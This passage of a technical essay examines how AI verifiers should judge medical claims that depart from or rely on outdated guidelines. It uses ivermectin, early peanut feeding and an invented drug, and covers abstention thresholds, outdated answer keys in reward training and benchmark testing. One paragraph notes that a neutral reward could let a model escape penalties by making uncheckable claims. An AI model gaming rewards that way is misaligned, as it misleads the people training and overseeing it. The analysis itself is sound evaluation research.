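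That same month the NIH dropped its advice against ivermectin and took no position, as The Hospitalist reported. The agency had invited a group of doctors who promoted the drug to present their case.

In March 2021 a trial of about 400 people in Colombia found that ivermectin didn't significantly shorten mild illness, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ivermectin For COVID*. At the end of that month the World Health Organization (WHO) advised using the drug only in trials because the evidence was of very low certainty, as Unitaid (2021) reported. An article soon claimed that WHO's data showed 81% fewer deaths. Science Feedback explained that this evidence came from small, weak studies and that more rigorous trials showed no significant benefit. A verifier that extracted the percentage without the certainty rating could have approved the claim and cited the WHO guideline as its source.

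Then, on 14 July 2021, the website Research Square withdrew one of the largest trials, which it had posted before peer review, because of plagiarism and anomalies in the data. The Egyptian study had reported a reduction in deaths of more than 90%, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* reports that, in the raw data, some patients seemed to have died before the trial began and the same four patients seemed to have been pasted in repeatedly.

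Many pooled analyses had included this trial, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked. Retraction notices also spread slowly. In *Correction*, Cruciani and colleagues admit they didn't know about the withdrawal when they submitted their review in August 2021. But they had rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low even with the Egyptian trial included, so a verifier that read their rating would have been cautious without knowing about the fraud.

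Sax, who had edited the journal that published Hill's analysis, apologised in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022). Hill had contacted the researchers behind the largest study, who repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. When Hill and colleagues redid the analysis in *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), the relative risk of death was 0.08 in the suspect trial and 0.96 (0.56 to 1.66) in the trials at low risk of bias.

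Large trials agreed with the revised result. *Effect of Early Treatment with Ivermectin among Patients with Covid-19* (March 2022) reports a Brazilian trial in which 14.7% of 679 patients on ivermectin and 16.3% of 679 on placebo went to hospital or needed a long emergency visit. The relative risk was 0.90 (0.70 to 1.16). In June 2022, Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19* concluded with moderate certainty that the drug makes little or no difference to deaths among outpatients. For people in hospital, the certainty of the evidence was still very low.

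In *Ivermectin for COVID-19 in adults in the community (PRINCIPLE)*, Hayward, Yu and colleagues (2024) found no effect on admissions or deaths in a British trial, but patients on ivermectin reported recovering about two days sooner. These patients knew they were taking the drug, which could explain the difference. Critical Care Reviews cites a 2026 analysis of 40 trials with 23,243 participants, in which the relative risk of death was 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) for hospital patients and 0.88 (0.55 to 1.42) for outpatients.

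### A rule that handles both cases

A verifier needs a rule that would have accepted early peanut feeding without also accepting ivermectin.

| Rule for passing a departure | Early peanut feeding | Ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until official guidance recommends it | Passes later in 2015 or in 2017 | Never passes |
| Accept any trial or pooled analysis with a significant benefit | Passes in February 2015 | Wrongly passes by January 2021 |
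| Require two positive trials | Still waiting after LEAP | Wrongly passes by January 2021 |
| Require a large trial of the right outcome, registered in advance, that others have repeated or whose data they can check | Passes in February 2015 | Never passes |

Requiring two trials fails in both cases because the rule depends on the number of studies, not on how trustworthy each one is. Waiting for guidance works fairly well. The delay was short for peanut, but it can be much longer, as it was for beta-blockers before surgery.

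The requirement for advance registration comes from Cochrane. In their 2022 update, the reviewers accepted only trials registered before starting. They removed 7 of the 14 trials in their previous version, one because it turned out not to be randomized and the rest because of this requirement.

LEAP shows why the last rule accepts open data as an alternative to replication. The team that had made the comparison with Israel also ran the trial, at a single British site. Waiting for a second group would have been wise with beta-blockers before surgery, but a verifier that always waited would have held back LEAP's sound result. Du Toit and colleagues put their datasets on a public website, and a US government safety board oversaw the trial. The raw data from the Egyptian trial, by contrast, were behind a password. Open data only help if somebody examines them, and a verifier could run simple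 checks itself, such as looking for duplicated patients or impossible dates.

Until a departure meets the rule, the verifier should report that the answer differs from the guideline and that the evidence doesn't settle whether the answer is right. It should mark the answer wrong only if there is good evidence against it. For ivermectin's effect on deaths among outpatients, that evidence was available by June 2022. For hospital patients, it took longer, and the 2026 analysis still doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

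This rule fits the two cases partly because it was designed with their outcomes in mind, so it needs testing on others. It would also be too strict for rare diseases and emergencies, where nobody can run a large trial. Many guidelines would also fail this standard. For example, the 2000 advice to keep peanuts from children until age three was not supported by a large trial.

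## Choosing between pass, fail and no verdict

In early 2021, the trials of ivermectin were too weak to settle whether it reduces deaths from COVID-19, so neither "true" nor "false" was a fair verdict on the claim that it does. A verifier needs other labels for cases like this, and a rule for what to do next, because somebody has to decide whether to release the answer.

### Five labels instead of two

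A verifier that can only answer true or false tends to label anything it can't confirm as false. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* cites earlier work in which such verifiers marked a claim true only when they found exact support, and marked claims false for various reasons. A doctor who reads "false" then can't tell whether the treatment is a mistake or the search found nothing, but a verifier with five labels can distinguish these cases.

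| Label | What the verifier found | Example with dorvane, the invented drug |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Current evidence that fits the patient and agrees with the claim | "People over 75 should take half the standard dose." The 2025 guideline sets that dose. |
| Contradicted | Current evidence that can't be right if the claim is right | "The guideline sets the full dose for people over 75." |
| Conflicting evidence | Sound sources on both sides, with no difference in patients, doses or outcomes to explain it | "Dorvane prevents falls." Two good trials found opposite effects. |
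| Not enough evidence | Nothing relevant, or only weak studies | "The full dose is safe after 75." There is only the report on eleven patients. |
| Supported only by superseded evidence | An old source that agrees, and a replacement that doesn't settle the point | "Patients need a kidney test every year." The 2018 guideline said so, but the 2025 revision says only "regularly". |

If the 2025 revision had asked for a test every six months, the claim about yearly tests would be contradicted.

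The verdict should also state how certain the evidence is, since "supported" may mean only that experts agree. It should name the source and its date so that the reader can look it up and check for a newer version.

### No support is different from contradiction

Suppose a verifier checks the claim "Dorvane is safe for people with gout" and retrieves ten passages about dorvane, none of which mentions gout. The right label is "not enough evidence", but verifiers sometimes treat a lack of evidence as refutation. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* used a language model to look for errors in the reasoning of six verifiers on 281 claims. In 6.4% of cases, GPT-5.4 treated evidence as contradicting the claim when it didn't, and Gemma 3 did so in 22.1%. These rates are approximate, because the judging model agreed only moderately with human annotators about this kind of error.

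A simple safeguard is to allow "contradicted" only when the verifier can quote a passage that is incompatible with the claim for the same patients, dose and date. A trial that found no significant benefit contradicts a claim of benefit only if its confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit. The exception is a source that ought to be complete, where a missing statement can count as a contradiction. For example, a claim that a guideline recommends a test is wrong if the verifier has read the whole guideline and found no such recommendation.

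A verdict of "not enough evidence" also depends on the search system. In the same study, GPT-5.4 judged the same claims using four search systems. It returned "no evidence" for 26% of claims with MedCPT, a search model trained on medical text, but for only 8% with Qwen3, a general-purpose one. Such a verdict should therefore list what the verifier searched. Even with Qwen3, only 14.5% of sampled passages were about the right subject and patients, came from a reliable source, took a clear position and were properly extracted, compared with 2% with MedCPT.

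Changing the source documents can reverse a verdict. One claim in the study was that dizziness on standing is also known as orthostatic hypotension. GPT-5.4 refuted it using medical reference texts, which define the condition as a measured drop in blood pressure that may cause no symptoms. A clinician had objected to the sentence for a similar reason. When GPT-5.4 used Google results, which included a hospital web page that treated the two terms as synonyms, it marked the claim supported.

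### What happens when "no evidence" counts as an error

The researchers also measured how well GPT-5.4 found errors that clinicians had identified, using 225 sentences from long answers about mental health and pregnancy care. Clinicians had originally marked all 225 as wrong, but five clinicians who reviewed them confirmed only 86 as errors. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

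| Labels treated as an error | Sentences flagged | Actually wrong | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 39 | 22 | 17 |
| Refuted or no evidence | 77 | 36 | 41 |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 102 | 48 | 54 |

Treating every unsupported claim as an error raised the number of errors caught from 22 to 48. But only 26 (41%) of the 63 extra sentences it flagged were wrong. Flagging 63 sentences at random would have done nearly as well, since 38% of all the sentences in the test were wrong. In this test, a verdict of "no evidence" or "ambiguous" barely helped predict whether a sentence was wrong, which is a good reason not to turn those verdicts into "false".

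The "refuted" label was more informative, but it still missed about three quarters of the errors. Searching the web instead of a fixed corpus didn't help. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high used eight times as many reasoning tokens but caught the same share of errors. The researchers conclude that these are fundamental limits of checking claims against retrieved passages. That is a strong conclusion from 86 errors in two specialties, particularly when clinicians disagreed so much about what counted as an error.

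### A decision rule based on costs

The labels describe the evidence, but someone still has to decide whether to pass the step, fail it or refer it to a person. Han and colleagues' verifier directly returns an action (pass, flag or reject). Keeping the label separate from the action is better, because the same evidence can justify different actions when the stakes differ.

Suppose that passing a wrong step costs 10, failing a right one costs 2 and referring a step to a person costs 1. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. If *q* is the probability that the step is wrong, the expected costs are

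pass: 10*q*

fail: 2(1 − *q*)

refer: 1

Passing has a lower expected loss than referring when 10*q* < 1, so the verifier should pass the step if *q* is below 0.1. Failing has a lower expected loss than referring when 2(1 − *q*) < 1, so it should fail the step if *q* is above 0.5. Between those values, it should refer the step. More generally, if the loss is *a* for a wrong pass, *b* for a wrong fail and *r* for a referral, the verifier should pass when *q* is below *r*/*a* and fail when *q* is above 1 − *r*/*b*, as long as the first threshold is lower than the second.

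| Situation | Pass a wrong step | Fail a right step | Refer | Pass if *q* is below | Fail if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A wrong step could kill | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Failing a right step delays a needed treatment | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reviewers are busy | 10 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Reviewers are very scarce | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

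When the possible harm is greater, the verifier passes fewer steps but doesn't fail more. The steps it no longer passes all go to reviewers, so a more dangerous task needs more reviewers. When reviewers are scarce, the middle range shrinks from both sides, and in the last row it disappears.

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they instead miss half the wrong steps sent to them, the cost of referring a step becomes 1 + 5*q*. At the starting costs, this is never the lowest of the options, so the verifier should not refer steps to them.

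The real costs of errors and reviews are hard to estimate. For online content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) prices a review at the reviewer's hourly pay and an undetected error at the business lost when customers leave. A stroke has no comparable price. But anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly choosing the ratios between such costs, and writing those ratios down lets clinicians object to them.

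The verifier also needs a value for *q*. Strong evidence puts it near 0 or 1, while conflicting or missing evidence usually leaves it in the middle. For steps that depart from a guideline, *q* depends heavily on how often such departures turn out to be right.

### When *q* is wrong

Suppose a verifier gives *q* = 0.05 to a group of steps, but 20% of them are wrong. It passes them all, for an average loss of 2, when referring them would have given a loss of 1. Overestimating *q* does less damage in this example. If the verifier gives *q* = 0.6 to steps of which 30% are wrong, it fails them all, for an average loss of 1.4 instead of 1.

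In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) tested a similar rule on IT help desk tickets. The penalty was 5 for sending a ticket to the wrong team, 1 for asking a person to sort it, and 0 for sending it to the right team. With these penalties, a model should route a ticket only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Gupta tried four language models with two prompts each, and all eight combinations were overconfident. With one prompt, GPT-4o-mini reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on 46%.

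Gupta then recalibrated the models, using their accuracy on other tickets to convert each stated confidence into a realistic one. This corrected their overall confidence but couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini's confidence became 48% for every ticket. Under the cost rule, seven of the eight combinations now referred all 1,000 tickets to a person, and the eighth referred all but 19.

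The method worked much better with a simple statistical model trained on about 33,000 labelled tickets. When that model could refer uncertain tickets, the average cost fell from 0.76 to 0.47 and the share sent to the wrong team fell from 15.3% to 3.5%. The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage, because they were mostly small and got no definitions of the categories. But it still shows that a cost rule is useful only if the model gives higher values of *q* to wrong steps than to right ones.

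A medical verifier may pass this test in one specialty and fail it in another. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty depended on the clinical specialty and the type of question. The verifier's operators should therefore compare *q* with actual error rates separately for each specialty.

### Searching again or asking

An abstention can lead to further checking. The verifier in *MedSNIP* searches again when it is unsure. If five rounds don't produce a confident verdict, it is given a final prompt to prefer abstaining to guessing "false". *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a verdict of "unknown" triggers a second check using SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms.

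*MedSNIP*'s instructions aren't entirely consistent. The prompt for ordinary rounds tells the verifier to mark a specific claim false if the evidence neither clearly supports nor refutes it. The final prompt allows "false" only with concrete refuting evidence. The verifier could therefore mark a claim false in round one but abstain in round five on the same inconclusive evidence.

Sometimes the missing information is about the patient and can't be found in the literature. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) split abstention into asking for one more fact about the case and deferring to a clinician. They showed three models a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each of 50 synthetic patient records, which gave 200 situations. The models chose different actions in 137 of them. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in half the cases where it had already seen the whole record.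 Asking makes sense when the verifier can name the fact it needs, such as the patient's kidney function, and explain how the answer would change the verdict.

### Claims that a verdict can't settle

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decide less, communicate more* that a single verdict is the wrong goal for many medical claims. They asked five clinical experts to check claims from health forums on Reddit. For each claim, the experts saw the original post and ten automatically retrieved abstracts of randomized trials, judged whether each abstract was relevant, then gave an overall verdict and explained it.

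The last of three rounds had five claims and 25 verdicts. In 20 of these, the expert chose "no relevant abstracts". Joseph and colleagues give four reasons why trials can't settle such claims: the claim may not involve a treatment, the trial would be unethical, it would be impractical, or its result wouldn't be useful enough for anyone to run it. For instance, one person with epilepsy wondered whether grapefruit changes how two seizure drugs work, and no trial had tested that combination.

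Other claims were too vague. Someone wrote that herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts couldn't agree on what that meant. The writer's real problem was that an ADHD drug seemed to stop working for part of each month, so a correct verdict on herbs wouldn't have addressed it. The experts also disagreed about how serious an error was. If pineapple juice eases sinus trouble only slowly, one expert might see the claim that it works within days as a small exaggeration and another as a harmful falsehood. The experts often wrote similar explanations even when they chose different labels.

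Agreement on the overall verdict was only 0.12, little better than chance, but the experts disagreed less than that score suggests. All five chose "no relevant abstracts" for three of the five claims, so they disagreed on only two, and this kind of score tends to be low when most answers are the same. The experts also saw only trial abstracts. Doctors would normally check a drug interaction in the product label or in small studies of drug levels in the blood, so "no relevant abstracts" doesn't mean the answer is unknown.

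Joseph and colleagues conclude that a checker should talk with the person, asking what they mean, pointing out mistaken assumptions, and suggesting related claims that evidence can settle. If there are no such claims, it should abstain. This is good advice for a system that talks to patients, but it is less relevant to a verifier that checks another model's answer about a well-described case, where the claims are usually more specific. Even there, the verifier should briefly explain its label, since the experts agreed more on reasons than on labels.

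### Coverage

With any of these options, a verifier can abstain so often that it stops being useful. If it judges only the easiest claims, it will be very accurate but leave people with all the difficult work. Gupta's recalibrated language models came close to this, since nearly every ticket still went to a person.

The remedy is to report coverage, the share of items the verifier passed or failed, alongside its accuracy on those items. In *MedSNIP*, the verifier's F1 score for finding false statements was 0.497 when it judged 97% of the test set. Requiring more confidence raised the score to 0.504 at 83% coverage and 0.552 at 61%. The improvement is modest given that more than a third of the statements got no verdict at 61% coverage, and it is uncertain because only about 59 of the 431 test statements were false. The researchers also tried to keep the gain at full coverage by using a verdict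 from the model's memory whenever the searching verifier was unsure. This worked on the development data but not on the test set.

Coverage also shows whether extra options help. Yang and Wu compared Qwen's results when it could only decide or abstain with its results when it could also ask. The second row below is calculated from the differences they report, and the last column uses invented penalties of 10 for a wrong decision and 1 for leaving a case to a person.

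| Qwen's options | Coverage | Accuracy when it decided | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide or abstain | 137 of 200 (69%) | 77% | 32 | 383 |
| Decide, ask or defer | 108 of 200 (54%) | 72% | 30 | 392 |

The extra options made Qwen decide less often without making it more accurate. With them, it avoided 14 of its 32 wrong decisions but also lost 43 of its 105 correct ones, and it made new mistakes elsewhere. A reader given only the accuracy would have missed that Qwen decided fewer cases, and one given only the number of wrong decisions would have seen a small improvement.

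Many models instead abstain too rarely. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, by Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain", which the models hardly ever chose. The prompt can also greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of questions when the prompt contained only instructions, and on 1% when it also included examples. Coverage therefore depends partly on the prompt operators choose, so they should measure it again whenever they change the prompt.

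Coverage can also mislead if the verifier gets credit for trivial claims, such as "dorvane is a drug". Operators should report coverage separately for claims that could change a patient's treatment.

### A verdict for a clinician

The verdict below is on the answer about the invented drug, for a patient who is 80: "She should take half the standard dose of dorvane and have a kidney test every year." The verdict uses the starting costs, and all its details are invented.

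| | Half the standard dose | Kidney test every year |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Supported | Supported only by superseded evidence |
| Certainty of evidence | Moderate; two randomized trials agree, but few patients were over 80 | Very low; the advice rested on expert opinion |
| Source | Dorvane guideline, 2025 revision, in force | Dorvane guideline, 2018 edition, replaced in 2025 |
| Evidence against | None found | None found; the 2025 revision says "regularly" and gives no interval |
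| Searched | Issuer's website, PubMed and retraction records, 4 December 2026 | The same |
| Probability that the claim is wrong | 4% | 30% |
| Action | Pass | Refer to you |

> The half dose follows the current guideline for a woman of 80. The trials excluded people on dialysis, so this verdict doesn't apply if she is on it. She needs kidney tests, but the current guideline no longer gives an interval. Yearly testing comes from the 2018 edition, and the search found no evidence that this is too often or too seldom, so the interval is your decision. Her latest kidney result was not in the case details and may affect your choice.

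## Grading, training and testing with answers that may be out of date

A clinician who reads a verifier's verdict can question it. But when developers use verdicts only as scores to select, train or rank other models, hardly anyone reads them, and a single outdated guideline in the corpus can affect thousands of answers. An outdated answer key can cause the same problem even when no verifier is used.

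### How an outdated verifier affects other models

Suppose the question is again how much dorvane an 80-year-old should take, and the verifier's corpus has the 2018 guideline (full dose) but not the 2025 revision (half dose).

The verifier can first do harm when it helps choose among several answers. If a model answers the question 32 times, giving "half dose" 20 times and "full dose" 12 times, a majority vote picks the half dose. Suppose the verifier scores each half-dose answer 0.3 and each full-dose answer 0.8. If the system weights votes by score, as with Med-PRM, the full dose wins by 9.6 to 6.0. A verifier that discards answers it judges wrong, like Med-TIV, could remove the half dose altogether.

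In training, the verdicts become rewards. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward *R<sub>i</sub>* with the group's average. In its simplest form, the learning signal is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* − average(*R*)

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose seven of eight attempts give the half dose and one gives the full dose, and the outdated verifier scores the full dose 1 and the half dose 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the one wrong attempt gets an *A* of +0.875 and each right attempt gets −0.125. The model had mostly learned the new rule, and training pushes it back towards the old one. If all eight attempts had given the half dose, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the question. An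 outdated reward therefore does the most damage where a model still sometimes gives the old answer, which is probably common when advice has changed recently.

Outdated answers can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the answer key is out of date on 20 of them. An updated model answers 180 questions correctly, including those 20, but it scores only 160, or 80%. An outdated model answers 150 correctly and gives the old answers to the 20 questions with outdated keys, so it scores 170, or 85%.

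No study described here follows an outdated guideline through all these steps. Researchers have shown directly that updated models can score worse against an outdated answer key, and that training on wrong labels produces a worse model, though most of the labels they examined were wrong for reasons other than age. The claim that an outdated corpus makes a verifier discard correct answers is inferred from the poisoning experiments, which tested models that answer questions rather than verifiers.

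### Training on wrong labels

The best evidence on training comes from MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as stroke risk. Its 11,100 answers came partly from GPT-4, which extracted the relevant facts from each note before a script did the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 answers in the test set.

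Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a calculator, work out each answer without seeing the original. They generally kept a new answer only if four of the five agreed, which left 887 answers. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 cases the copies agreed that nobody could calculate the score from the notes. These 286 cases make up 27% of the test set. The researchers call this a minimum because it leaves out the 160 questions on which the copies didn't agree.

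Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician per question. Their results matched the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10. If the original answers were wrong at the same rate across all 286 disputed questions, about 22% of the test set would be wrong, not counting the 160 unresolved questions.

Ye and colleagues describe three kinds of error but don't say how common each was. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin reading of 17.1 for albumin, a different blood protein that could not reach that level in a living person. In another, a script counted one part of a coma score twice. Other questions made no sense for the patient, such as one that involved correcting for high blood sugar when the patient's blood sugar was low.

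Only one of the examples involves an outdated rule. Doctors compare opioids by converting doses into the equivalent amount of morphine. Under older CDC guidance, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12. Under the current guidance, they multiply them by 4.7. A patient on 80 mg a day is taking the equivalent of 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Some US states still appear to use the old rule, so the right answer depends on the place as well as the date.

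To test how wrong labels affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Before training, both scored 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. After training, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4%, and the copy trained on the recalculated answers scored 51.9%.

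That gap was measured on the questions where the two sets of answers differed most. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 questions, and even that may be an overestimate, because the answer key for those questions came mostly from the same Gemini process that supplied the second copy's rewards. On three related tests, the gap was about one point. Training on the flawed labels still improved the first copy by 10 points.

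The experiment is only an analogy for outdated guidance, which could have a larger or smaller effect. The effect could be larger because an outdated dose is the same wrong answer every time, so a model can easily learn it, unlike haphazard misreadings of blood tests. But it could be smaller because few answer keys are likely to be out of date on a quarter of their questions.

### When updating a model lowers its score

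Most of the answer key is out of date for the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, which tests cancer treatment decisions using guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of US cancer centres. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, had experts compare MedGUIDE's liver and lung cancer questions with the latest guidelines. The NCCN revises its liver cancer guideline one to three times a year, and 92.2% of the liver questions still matched. It issues four to six versions a year of its guideline on the main type of lung cancer, and only 43.8% of those questions still matched.

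Huang and colleagues looked for the best way to teach a model new guidance. They asked Qwen3-4B whether current NCCN recommendations were correct and collected the ones it rejected. They turned these into training questions in four formats and trained a separate copy of the model on each format. They tested the copies on MedGUIDE and on SEER-Bench, their own test of cancer staging (judging how far a cancer has spread), whose answer key is current.

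| Training format | Lung, MedGUIDE (mostly outdated key) | Lung, SEER-Bench (current key) | Liver, MedGUIDE (mostly current key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.7% | 44.8% | 63.1% |
| Match several cases to a shared list of answers | 23.2% | 58.4% | 82.1% |
| Select all correct options | 24.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Fill in the blank | 28.7% | 55.1% | 66.4% |
| Short answer | 26.8% | 53.2% | 67.9% |

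All four copies improved on the two tests with current answer keys and got worse on the one with an outdated key. The matching format ranked first on both current tests and last on the outdated one. A developer who had only the outdated lung questions would have concluded that updating harmed the model and that the fill-in-the-blank format harmed it least.

Four other ways of updating the model, two that retrieve documents and two that edit the model's stored knowledge, also scored below the base model on the outdated lung questions. One of the editing methods scored lower on the liver questions too, so it may simply have damaged the model. The other three methods improved on the liver questions, which makes the outdated answer key a more likely explanation for their lower lung scores.

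The comparison still has weaknesses. Staging a lung cancer is a different task from choosing its treatment, so a model could improve at one and get worse at the other. The scores on the outdated lung questions are also oddly high, at 85.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.1% for GPT-5.4. If the key is wrong on every question that no longer matches the guideline, a fully up-to-date model should score about 44%. Either these models gave the old answer to many of the questions, or the keyed answer is often still the best option available. Rescoring the same responses against a corrected key would show which.

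### How common outdated answers are

Outdated answers seem to be much rarer in medical exams than in MedGUIDE's lung questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the answer key for 612 of them. These were 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models missed, and 60 random questions that all twelve got right. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined all 136 objections, and 125 stood.

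| Problem with the key | Questions |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 63 |
| Another answer is equally defensible | 37 |
| Wrong answer | 22 |
| Outdated answer | 3 |

Only 3 of the 612 answers, about 0.5%, were labelled outdated. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed their ranking.

The audit was poorly suited to finding outdated answers, though. If all the models have learned the same outdated rule, they all agree with an outdated key, and the question looks easy. The twelve models agreed with the key on 1,448 questions, and the auditor reviewed only 60 of these. It found no problems, but a sample of 60 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 5%, or some 70 questions. The auditor was also a language model that was given only the question, the options and the key, so it could have missed a recent change, and no clinician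 checked its findings.

Exams and guideline tests probably differ this much because exams mostly cover settled knowledge. The risk of outdated answers is greatest for tests built directly on guidelines in fast-moving fields, and these tests are also a natural source of rewards for training a medical model.

### Rewards for following the right route

A reward can also depend on how a model reaches its answer. In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compare a model's reasoning with a reference graph, a set of facts joined by links such as "weak kidneys slow the removal of dorvane". To build each graph, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain the answer to a case and kept the explanation only if its answer matched the answer key. Other models then extracted the links and traced the path back from the conclusion.

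The reasoning reward combines three measures:

- node coverage: how closely, on average, each reference fact resembles its nearest match in the model's reasoning
- structural correctness: the share of reference links that appear in the reasoning
- chain completeness: the share of reference links that appear and also join up into one connected group

Suppose the reference graph runs from "over 75" to "weak kidneys", then to "slow removal of dorvane" and finally to "half dose". Another model starts from the patient's blood test, concludes that her kidneys are weak, and finds the half dose in the guideline's table for kidney patients. This reasoning is valid but contains none of the three reference links, so it scores 0 on the second and third measures. It gets partial credit on the first for mentioning weak kidneys and the half dose, and a separate reward for the correct answer. All three measures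 also count only what the reasoning includes from the graph, so they don't directly penalise false statements the model adds.

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, designed GuIDER to deal with the problem of several valid routes. During training, the model writes four candidate routes through the guideline for each case, and an answer earns credit for resembling them. The total reward is

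*R* = *a* × (1 + 0.2 × *p*)

Here *a* is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the score for the route:

*p* = Σ (*w<sub>m</sub>* × *s<sub>m</sub>* × *J<sub>m</sub>*)

For each candidate route *m*, *s* measures how much of a single annotated route it covers, *J* is the share of words it has in common with the model's reasoning, and *w* is a weight that rises steeply with *s*.

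GuIDER is more flexible than MedCEG, but it is less open to other routes than it first appears. A candidate that covers none of the annotated route has an *s* of 0 and adds nothing, however sound it is. If *s* runs from 0 to 1, a candidate that covers half the annotated route gets about a twelfth of the weight of one that covers all of it. Bhatt and Zitnik also acknowledge that counting shared words can miss matching steps that are worded differently.

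Rewarding only correct answers prevents a model from earning rewards for plausible reasoning that leads to the wrong treatment. It also makes the answer key more important. If the key still lists the full dose, a model that correctly answers "half dose" gets no reward however it reasoned, while one that follows the old guideline gets the full reward and a bonus.

GuIDER's results show why following a guideline and being right need separate scores. When Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B to imitate annotated routes as well as answers, its adherence score on MedGUIDE rose from 53.1 to 71.3, but its accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.0. GuIDER scored 73.5 for adherence and 82.5 for accuracy. But Bhatt and Zitnik trained GuIDER on MedGUIDE as well as testing it there, so some of that accuracy may be agreement with superseded lung cancer guidance.

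Allowing more routes can't correct an outdated key. A safer reward would leave out questions whose key is past its review date. When the verifier abstains on an attempt, training could give that attempt the average reward of the others, so that *A* is 0 and the attempt becomes neither more nor less likely. Baichuan-M3's reward was instead lower for uncertain claims, which could teach a model to avoid correct statements that the corpus doesn't cover. With the neutral reward, however, a model could escape penalties by making claims that nobody can check, so developers should watch whether the share of such claims rises during training.

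### Testing a verifier

An ordinary benchmark won't show how a verifier handles outdated guidance, because the answer key usually matches the guidance that was current when the key was written. A better test has three parts.

The first uses matched pairs of current and superseded documents. The question and the answers stay the same, and only the documents or the date change.

| Date of question | Documents supplied | Right verdict on "half dose" | Right verdict on "full dose" |
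|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2025 guideline | Supported | Contradicted |
| 2026 | 2018 guideline, with no information on whether it still applies | No verdict | No verdict |
| 2026 | Both, with dates in force | Supported | Contradicted |
| 2021 | Both, with dates in force | Contradicted | Supported |

The check in the last row detects verifiers that always prefer the newest document. Each check should run several times, since a model's verdict can vary even when nothing has changed.

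The second part mixes correct and incorrect departures from guidelines in known proportions. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is a useful model for the incorrect ones. It pairs each correct chain of reasoning with a corrupted version, using 14 types of error. A verifier they trained for the task had a combined score of 86.6% but missed nearly half of the skipped prerequisites and about a third of the missing safety checks. The benchmark takes its correct chains from existing benchmarks, so it doesn't test whether a verifier accepts a correct answer when the guideline is wrong.

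Real examples of correct departures from guidance come from periods when decisive evidence was out but the guidance had not yet changed, such as the months after the 2015 peanut trial. The use of ivermectin for COVID-19 is an example of an incorrect departure. Clinicians should check every item. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, physician review of the training data cut a verifier's false alarms on correct chains from 5.6% to 2.1%.

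The test needs more correct departures than a verifier would normally encounter, or the measured acceptance rate will be too imprecise. If the verifier accepts 8 of 40, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%.

The third part is a replay with the corpus frozen at past dates. In the peanut case, the tester would remove every document published after January 2015, ask for a verdict, then move the cutoff to March 2015 and ask again. The verdict on early feeding for babies like those in the trial should change from "not enough evidence" to "supported". For ivermectin, the verdict should stay at "not enough evidence" throughout early 2021. The frozen corpus also has to exclude later retraction notices and corrections. The tester can then measure how long the verifier took to respond to good evidence and how often bad evidence changed its verdict. The replay should include practices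 that later trials confirmed, because otherwise a verifier that always answered "not enough evidence" would score well.

The training data for a language model trained in 2026 already includes the outcomes of these cases, which makes the replay too easy. Testers can ask for a verdict without documents to see how much the model can answer from its training data, or they can use changes made after its training. Cases about invented drugs avoid the problem completely, but they lack the confusing literature that surrounds real drugs.

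### What overall accuracy hides

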